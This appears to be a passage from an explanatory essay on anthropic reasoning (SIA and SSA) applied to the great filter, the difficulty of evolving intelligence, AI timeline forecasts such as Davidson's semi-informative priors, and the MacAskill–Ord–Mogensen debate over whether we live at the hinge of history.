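Despite its reassuring title, the post's argument makes only one kind of AI catastrophe less likely, the kind in which the AI spreads through space. An AI that killed everyone and never left the solar system would leave the sky empty, so it would be part of a future filter, which SIA makes more likely. Grace's (2010) thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, compares SIA, SSA and Neal's method, which takes as evidence only that someone with your exact memories exists. SIA and Neal's method both imply that people have underestimated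 the risk of extinction, and so does SSA for some choices of reference class. A reader of her summary, *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, inferred that AI should concern us less, relative to other existential risks, than we would otherwise think. That follows only to the extent that a dangerous AI would spread through space.

The argument for a filter ahead depends much more on SIA than on the empty sky, because SIA is needed to rule out the explanation that life is rare. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* cites 2018 work by Anders Sandberg and colleagues in which the uncertainty about how often life begins spans more than 200 orders of magnitude. With that much uncertainty, we could easily be alone because life is rare, so an empty sky is not strong evidence of a filter ahead.

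SIA may also undermine the conclusion about AI. A civilisation that spread through space could simulate enormous numbers of people with experiences like ours. Because SIA counts these people too, it may favour a universe with one successful civilisation and many simulations over a universe with a million failed civilisations. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that this arguably makes Grace's argument irrelevant, and add that advanced AI would make it easier to create very large simulated populations. A comment on *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* reports a similar result from a quantitative model, where SIA no longer implies doom once simulations of beings like us are included. SIA can therefore be evidence for or against powerful AI, depending on whether simulated people could be conscious and how many there would be.

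### How hard intelligence was to evolve

Observer counts also affect estimates of how difficult AI is to build. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have argued that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should manage it before long. Shulman and Bostrom point out a gap in this reasoning, which is that everyone who asks how hard intelligence is to produce lives on a planet where it evolved, whether that happens on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

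If intelligence evolves easily rather than with difficulty, there are about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with people like us, so SIA favors easy evolution by that factor. Even if other evidence made hard evolution a trillion trillion times as likely as easy evolution, someone who accepts SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that hard evolution is false, provided her prior doesn't rule out easy evolution. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that SIA counts only observers with our evidence. Our planet took 4.5 billion years to produce us, and we see no sign of other civilizations. If intelligence always evolved quickly, fewer observers would have this evidence, so SIA may favor a moderate level of difficulty.

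Under SSA with a reference class of evolved intelligent beings, the fact that we evolved is no evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. We have to look instead at parts of the evolutionary record that could have gone differently without preventing our existence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses evolved memory and tool use independently of us, and so did crows and elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours more recently. This suggests that getting from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals was not extremely hard. It is less informative about the origin of nervous systems, or about the final step to human intelligence, for which there is no second example on Earth.

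The timing of evolution on Earth provides further evidence. Hanson imagines people who have an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. Among those who succeed, the hard locks all tend to take about the same time, even if one of them would normally take a million years. The time left at the end is also similar to the typical gap between hard locks. Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another 1.1 billion years. If evolving intelligence required seven steps like the hard locks, only 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth. The model also makes it very likely that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SSA gives the evolutionary argument mixed and perhaps moderate support, while SIA gives it strong support.

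An improper prior can enter through a related argument of Carter's. Let t be the average time that intelligence would take to evolve on a planet like Earth if the planet stayed habitable indefinitely. Carter says we have no idea what t is, so we should spread our prior over a very wide range. Values far below Earth's habitable period are unlikely, because intelligence would have appeared much sooner than it did. Values far above that period are still possible, since we could only find ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved in time. Most of the remaining probability is on very large values, so intelligence is probably rare.

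Shulman and Bostrom describe the prior only as very broad. A natural choice is 1/t, which gives every tenfold range the same weight. The following calculation is our own. Once t is much larger than the habitable period, the chance of intelligence arriving when it did, given that it arrived in time, hardly depends on t. The posterior weights therefore stay close to 1/t, and their total is infinite, so there is no proper posterior without a cutoff. With a cutoff of 10¹⁵ years, the probability that t exceeds a trillion years is about 54%. With a cutoff of 10¹⁰⁰ years, it is 97%. Gott's prior has the same form, 1/N, but SSA supplies another factor of 1/N that makes the posterior proper. Carter's argument has no such factor, so its estimate of how rare intelligence is depends on an arbitrary cutoff. The evidence from octopuses and hard steps doesn't depend on one.

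### What current AI forecasts start from

When Shulman and Bostrom wrote in 2012, evolution was one of the few sources of evidence about how hard human-level AI would be to build. Forecasters can now measure AI systems directly. The AI Futures Project tries to predict the arrival of an Automated Coder, a system so good that an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its model starts with measurements by the research organisation METR of the longest coding tasks that AI systems can complete, where a task's length is the time it takes skilled people. From these, the forecasters estimate how much effective computing power an Automated Coder would require, and then when a company will have that much.

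*Q1 2026 timelines update* (April 2026) moved the median date of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the group had adopted a newer version of METR's measurements. In August, the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had shortened slightly again.

The Forecasting Research Institute instead surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records. In its April and May 2026 survey, reported in *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), both groups expected AI to have more impact than they had nine months earlier. Their dates are still much later than Kokotajlo's. The experts' median for artificial general intelligence is 2050, assuming that it arrives this century. But under the survey's demanding definition, AI must outperform all but the best professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, so an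 Automated Coder could arrive decades earlier without contradicting these forecasts.

A forecast that goes from task lengths to computing power to a date needs no prior over N, the number of people who will ever live, so the conglomerability objection doesn't affect it. Nor does the objection affect an expert's extrapolation from what AI systems could do last year. Any of these forecasters might use an improper prior for something else, such as how long progress takes to double, and the objection could then apply to that prior. A panel member might also be thinking about the doomsday argument, but the survey questions don't require it.

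Someone who accepts SSA could still update one of these forecasts on her birth rank. She would first need an opinion about what happens to humanity after an Automated Coder arrives, because its arrival alone doesn't determine N. Suppose she thinks AI may end human births, in either 2030 or 2060. The total number of humans ever born would be about 118 billion in the first case and 122 billion in the second, so SSA shifts the odds between those dates by less than 4%. But it can shift the odds between a catastrophe at either date and a future of 100 trillion people by a factor of more than 800.

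## Priors on whether a decisive event comes this century

In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) uses SSA to judge your place in a ranking of people by influence, much as the doomsday argument uses it to judge your place in the order of births. He argues against Derek Parfit's claim that we live during "the hinge of history", and describes two views that could support it. On the Time of Perils view, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens have made extinction unusually likely for a few centuries, after which humanity will have grown wiser or spread to other planets. On the Value Lock-In view, someone will soon invent a technology, probably superintelligent AI, that lets its controllers impose their values on the whole future.

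MacAskill calls a time influential if a person can do a lot of expected good by spending resources directly rather than investing them. An altruist who invests at 5% a year has 17,000 times as much after two centuries, so she needs a good reason to spend now, such as living at the hinge of history. MacAskill tests a version of the hinge hypothesis on which we are among the most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

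### One in a million trillion

Under SSA, your prior probability of being among the m most influential of N people is m/N. In the same way, a random Scot has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among the 100 funniest people in Scotland. MacAskill estimates that a trillion trillion people are still to come if humanity settles one star in a thousand across the Milky Way. The chance of being among the million most influential is then one in a million trillion. If there are only a hundred trillion people, the chance is one in 100 million.

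Evidence can overcome a tiny prior. Any particular order of a shuffled deck has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet you believe what you see when you look at the cards. But if they come out in perfect order, you suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the evidence that we live at the hinge of history is like the perfect order, because it has a good alternative explanation, that we reason badly about our own importance. Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes evidence that favors the claim by a factor of about 10 million. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance provides a factor of about 3, and MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about AI or extinction do much better.

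This prior is uniform over a known, finite number of people, so it sums to one and satisfies conglomerability. Any objection to it must therefore rest on something other than impropriety or a failure of conglomerability.

### Ord's falling prior

MacAskill had posted an earlier version online in 2019, and the philosopher Toby Ord replied that the conclusion depended mostly on the choice of prior. Ord thinks that when the future has no fixed end, a prior over dates should give less probability to later dates. One reason is that some decisive events can happen only once. If humanity dies out or locks in its values in one century, no later century can be the first in which that happens.

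Suppose the event has the same unknown chance p in every period, and you consider every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. This is the assumption behind Laplace's rule of succession. Averaging over p, the chance that the event first comes in period t is

average of p(1 − p)^(t−1) = 1/(t(t + 1))

which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. These add up to 1. The chance of getting through n periods without the event is 1/(n + 1), and the chance that it then comes in the next one is 1/(n + 2).

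*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so if a decisive event has not yet happened, the rule gives the coming century a chance of 1 in 2,002. Ord prefers to count lives instead of centuries, because far more people live in a modern century than in an ancient one. By that count, he puts the coming century at about a twentieth of human history so far, which gives a chance of about 1 in 20. He also likes a prior of Jeffreys's that makes values of p near 0 and 1 more likely than those in between. It gives a chance of 1/(2n + 2) for the next period, or about 1 in 40 for the coming century.

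Under Laplace's rule, the chance that x lives pass without the event, given that n already have, is close to n/x, the formula for k = 1. Under Jeffreys's prior, it is close to the square root of n/x, the formula for k = 0.5. With the birth figures used earlier, Laplace's rule therefore gives a 10% chance of the event in the coming century, the same as Gott's prior, and Jeffreys's prior gives 5%, the same as the exponent of 0.5.

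Ord points out the link to Gott. Both methods give even odds that at least as many people will live in the future as have lived so far, and a 1% chance that we are in the first 1%. Gott starts from improper weights of 1/N, and SSA contributes another factor of 1/N, while Laplace's prior already falls off as 1/N², and learning that the event has not happened yet only rules out totals that are too small. Jeffreys's prior therefore also gives the forecast for k = 0.5, without the violation of conglomerability on which it previously rested.

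That holds only if she doesn't apply SSA as well. If the event is extinction, someone who accepts SSA and uses Laplace's prior as her prior over N has to multiply by 1/N again, which raises the risk for the century from 10% to 20%. SIA would cancel this factor, but only after she takes her birth rank into account, because the expected N under Laplace's prior is infinite.

Ord doesn't regard the infinite expectation as a flaw. He notes that each tenfold range of totals contributes equally to the expectation, so a prior that makes a vast future very unlikely can still make reducing extinction risk enormously valuable. He grants that this may be fragile. If the total number of people could never exceed 10¹⁰⁰, the expected total under Gott's posterior would be only about 205 times the number born so far, or 24 trillion.

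Ord mistakenly says that his prior gives the event an equal chance of falling in centuries 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000, and the mistake matters for conglomerability. Laplace's rule gives 91% to the first ten centuries, 8% to the next ninety and under 1% to the nine hundred after that. Only an improper prior, with weights of 1/t, would treat all tenfold ranges equally.

### What MacAskill objects to

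MacAskill's main complaint is that the rule gives the wrong answer for similar claims. The first person who ever lived would have to give herself a 50% chance of being the strongest person in history, even if she knew that billions would follow. In a smaller case, suppose she knows that there will be exactly three people. By Laplace's rule, their chances of being the most influential are

1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 3/4

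although one of the three must be the most influential.

Ord answers that he would not use the rule for a superlative when the population is known, but would use it when the population is radically uncertain or when an early occurrence rules out a later one. That seems right, because the missing quarter of the probability is the chance that the event has not happened by the third period. Allowing for that chance makes sense for a lock-in of values, which may never come, but not for a title that somebody has to hold.

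So Ord and MacAskill are assigning priors to different claims, as MacAskill observed, but Ord thinks the claims are connected. If extinction or lock-in came next century, it would be unsurprising if people alive now were among the most influential ever. MacAskill's prior therefore implies that neither is likely to come soon, an inference Ord compares to the presumptuous philosopher's. MacAskill's low prior also depends on assuming that humanity will last a very long time, which is one of the points in dispute.

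MacAskill also points out that the answer depends on when you start counting, which could be the origin of mammals, of *Homo sapiens*, of civilisation or of the information age. Ord replies that the starting point matters less when you count lives, because populations were small for so long. His reply works for early starting points but not for late ones. If you count only the 9.7 billion people born since 1950, Laplace's rule gives a 58% chance of a decisive event in the coming century.

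Another worry is that the rule can be applied to too many events. It would give the same chance to a lock-in of utilitarian values, of Kantian values and of fascist values, and together these chances would make some lock-in almost certain. Ord suggests asking, for each kind of event, how long you would have expected it to take to have an even chance of happening, and using the rule only to update that estimate as time passes.

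The rule also fits the past poorly. With periods of a century, it gave only a 1 in 2,001 chance that no decisive event would have happened by now. Ord concedes that this reflects badly on the prior, though he doesn't think it rules the prior out. Counting in lives makes the problem far worse, because starting with a chance of 1/2 for the first life leaves less than a one in 100 billion chance of getting this far. As the periods shrink towards zero, the prior becomes improper in the limit, since weights of 1/t² have an infinite sum near t = 0. The prior therefore depends on the length of a period, even though Ord's figure for the next century barely does.

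### The average of 1/N

MacAskill's one in a million trillion also assumes that N is known to be enormous. In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) works out what SSA implies when N is uncertain. If N is sure to be at least m, the law of total probability makes your overall chance of being among the m most influential people

m × average of 1/N

which can be far larger than m divided by the average of N. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. Counting only people alive now or still to come, the short future alone gives you a chance of 10% × 1 million/7.7 billion, or 1 in 77,000, of being among the million most influential. That is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure.

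MacAskill's 2019 version made this mistake explicitly. He took a 0.01% chance that civilisation would last a trillion years, which implies an average of at least a million centuries, and concluded that this century had a one in a million chance of being the most influential. William Kiely, a commenter, pointed out that the same reasoning applies to each of the ten billion possible centuries, so their probabilities would add up to 10,000. MacAskill agreed that he should have used the harmonic mean, which is 1 divided by the average of 1/N. With even odds of 200 billion and 200 trillion people, the ordinary average is about 100 trillion, while the harmonic mean is about 400 billion.

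He also defended his conclusion by arguing that being the most influential person in a short history is not worth much, so people who care about the long run should assume a large future and set their prior within it. Kiely replied that a history may be short because its people failed to prevent a catastrophe, in which case they had great influence and wasted it. Mogensen makes a similar point about Parfit, who called this the most dangerous period in our history. On MacAskill's definition, anyone who knew that we lived at the hinge of history would know that humanity was going to survive, and would have no reason to worry about extinction this century. Mogensen suggests requiring only that the expected population be astronomical, and his calculation shows that the prior then need not be tiny.

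He adds that the argument still fails if we compare ourselves only with people in the past. At least 100 billion people have already lived, so SSA gives us at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of being among the million most influential so far. But MacAskill also argues that influence has been rising throughout history and will probably continue to rise. This second argument relies on our being more influential than anyone before us, so MacAskill can't also treat that as too unlikely to believe.

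Given N, a person's chance of being the most influential ever is 1/N. If her prior over N is flat up to a cutoff M, that chance averages approximately ln M/M, which is about 6 in 10²³ for M = 10²⁴ and shrinks to zero as M grows. Someone with an unbounded flat prior is therefore certain that she is not the most influential person ever, nor among the most influential million. This alone doesn't break conglomerability, because 1/N gets arbitrarily close to zero as N grows.

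The violation appears if she learns her rank in influence, where rank 1 is the most influential person. SSA treats this rank like birth rank, so the flat prior fails in the same way. Whatever her rank is, she becomes certain that she is in the most influential millionth of humanity, even if ten billion people are more influential than her.

### Which priors over dates are proper

Laplace's and Jeffreys's priors are both beta distributions. Beta(α, β) represents your beliefs about p if you had in effect already seen α successes and β failures. After n real failures, the chance of success in the next period is α/(α + β + n). Laplace's prior is Beta(1, 1) and Jeffreys's is Beta(½, ½). Ord also mentions Beta(0, 0), which represents having seen nothing.

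| Prior | Weight on the event first coming in period t | Total weight | Chance in the next period after n without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over T periods | 1/T | 1 | 1/(T − n) |
| Beta(1, 1) | 1/(t(t + 1)) | 1 | 1/(n + 2) |
| Beta(½, ½) | falls off as 1/t^1.5 | 1 | 1/(2n + 2) |
| Beta(0, 0) | 1/(t − 1) from the second period on | infinite | 0 |
| Flat, no last period | the same for every t | infinite | 0 |

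The first three priors are proper and satisfy conglomerability in every countable partition, so conglomerability can't be used to choose between MacAskill's uniform prior and Ord's falling one. The last two are improper. With Beta(0, 0), a single period without the event leaves weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on for its coming one, two or three periods later. As in Carter's argument about evolution, no second factor makes these weights proper. As proper beta priors approach Beta(0, 0), the chance that the event comes by any given later date falls to zero. On de Finetti's reading, every century has probability zero, like the tickets in his lottery, so the prior violates conglomerability in at least one countable partition.

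In this setting, trying to express complete ignorance produces a confident forecast that no decisive event will happen. A beta prior gives a sensible forecast for AI only if it includes some information.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, did this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI research began. Each year she hears how much work and computing power have gone into the field and whether anyone has built AGI, but nothing else about what AI systems can do.

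If each year is a trial, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the first year after 2020 and a 20% chance by the end of 2036. Davidson rejects these figures because the same rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% within the first ten years. The figures also depend on an arbitrary choice of trial length. The chance of success within the first decade would have been 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. In the discussion of *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, Davidson attributes the problem to the rule giving the first trial a 50% chance of success, however long the trial is.

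He therefore chooses the first-trial probability himself, from the record of comparable projects. He lists 11 successful efforts in science and technology, with a median completion time of 75 years. He also uses the frequency of inventions that transformed society and the rate at which mathematical conjectures are resolved, about 1 in 170 per year. He calls all these comparisons weak, but uses them to set a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100 per year, with 1/300 as his central figure.

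With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one imaginary success, the prior is Beta(1, 299). The chance that AGI first arrives in year t is

299/((298 + t)(299 + t))

This prior is nearly flat for the first few decades and later falls off as 1/t². It sums to one and has a median of 299 years. Laplace's rule has the same form with 1 in place of 299, so Davidson in effect gave the prior a realistic scale. Ord had suggested doing this by asking how long you would expect to wait for an even chance. If the first-trial probability shrank towards zero, the prior would approach a flat prior with no last period, and the probability of any given date would approach zero.

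A realistic first-trial probability also makes the forecast less sensitive to the start date, which was MacAskill's worry. Under Laplace's rule, moving the start of AI research from 1956 to 2000 raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 43%. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the same change raises it only from 4.2% to 4.8%, because someone who never expected quick success learns little from a few decades of failure. The forecast also depends on the number of imaginary successes. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, reducing that number from 1 to 0.1 lowers the probability from 8.9% to 2%, because each failure then counts for more.

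Davidson also counted trials in other ways. If a trial is a 1% increase in the total years of work that researchers have put into AI, the central estimate for 2036 rises from 4% to 8%. If it is a 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system so far, the estimate is 15%. These estimates are higher because he expected both inputs to grow fast, so that each year would contain more trials. Combining these two counts with the earlier one, and giving an initial weight of 10% to AGI being impossible, he estimated a probability of 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

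Readers disputed the framework from both sides. One defended Laplace's rule, noting that the participants in the 1956 workshop had themselves been very optimistic. Davidson replied that if you had initially given AGI a 20% chance of being impossible and otherwise followed Laplace's rule, the rule would have predicted so poorly that by 2020 you would be over 90% confident that AGI was impossible. Your probability of AGI by 2036 would then be below 2%. Starting with a less optimistic first-trial probability of 1/100, instead of Laplace's 1/2, would raise that forecast to 6.3%.

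A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the framework, objected that AI research has no clear first trial to assign a probability to. Davidson addresses this in his report by treating the distribution over the total amount of effort as the prior, and the trials as a convenient way of constructing it. But someone still has to choose that distribution, and Davidson says his choices are highly subjective.

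AGI in Davidson's sense did not arrive by the end of 2025. He had calculated in advance that this would lower his central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. Some forecasters who measure AI systems directly now expect much faster progress than that. They use the evidence he left out, and he meant his figures only as a starting point for people who would then consider it. He also said such a prior is less useful when you can measure how fast a field is approaching its goal.

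### From importance to a short future

We could respond to the low prior probability that we are among the most important people ever by concluding that the future is short, instead of doubting the arguments for our importance. Mogensen develops this idea in *Doomsday rings twice* (2019), supposing that either 100 billion or 100 trillion people will ever live, and that in both cases the most important are the ten billion who live through the time of perils, because they can affect whether humanity survives. They make up 10% of everyone in the short history and 0.01% in the long one. Under SSA, finding yourself among them favors the short history by 1,000 to 1, which raises a 5% prior for it to 98%.

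This is the doomsday shift with importance in place of birth rank, and the prior is again proper. Mogensen thinks that SIA doesn't cancel the shift this time, because other evidence has already offset SIA. Knowing that you occupy a particular place and time, which only one person occupies on either hypothesis, favors the short history by 1,000 to 1 and so cancels SIA. Your birth rank then adds nothing, because your place and time already imply that you were born before anyone who exists only in the long history. But they don't imply that you are important, so learning that you are shifts the odds by another factor of 1,000 toward the short history, and SIA can't offset this second factor.

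Whether this second shift occurs depends on a prior that Mogensen doesn't discuss and on which MacAskill and Ord disagree. Once the updates from SIA and from your location cancel, the shift depends on how likely the person at your location was to be important, given each history. If the ten billion important people were equally likely to be anywhere in the order of births, that chance is 10% in the short history and 0.01% in the long one, and the shift follows. But if a dangerous period was bound to come when people first gained the power to destroy themselves, however long history lasted afterwards, the chance is the same in both histories and there is no second shift. Ord's view that decisive events tend to come early supports this second assumption, which also fits Mogensen's stipulation that the same ten billion people are important in both cases.

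Mogensen considers whether we could accept the shift without concluding that humanity's future is short. If the risk of extinction stayed at its present level, which he puts at about 15% a century, we would not be unusual, but humanity would have less than an even chance of lasting another 450 years, so the future would be short anyway. If the risk instead rose again when the stars burn out, far fewer future lives would be at stake by then, so the people who faced that danger would still be less important than we are.

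Mogensen leans towards resolving the problem by doubting that we can affect the long-run future at all. We might be as helpless as the triceratops were against the asteroid. If so, we are not especially important, and we can't treat our importance as evidence that extinction is near. He leaves open whether reducing extinction risk should still be a high priority on this view.
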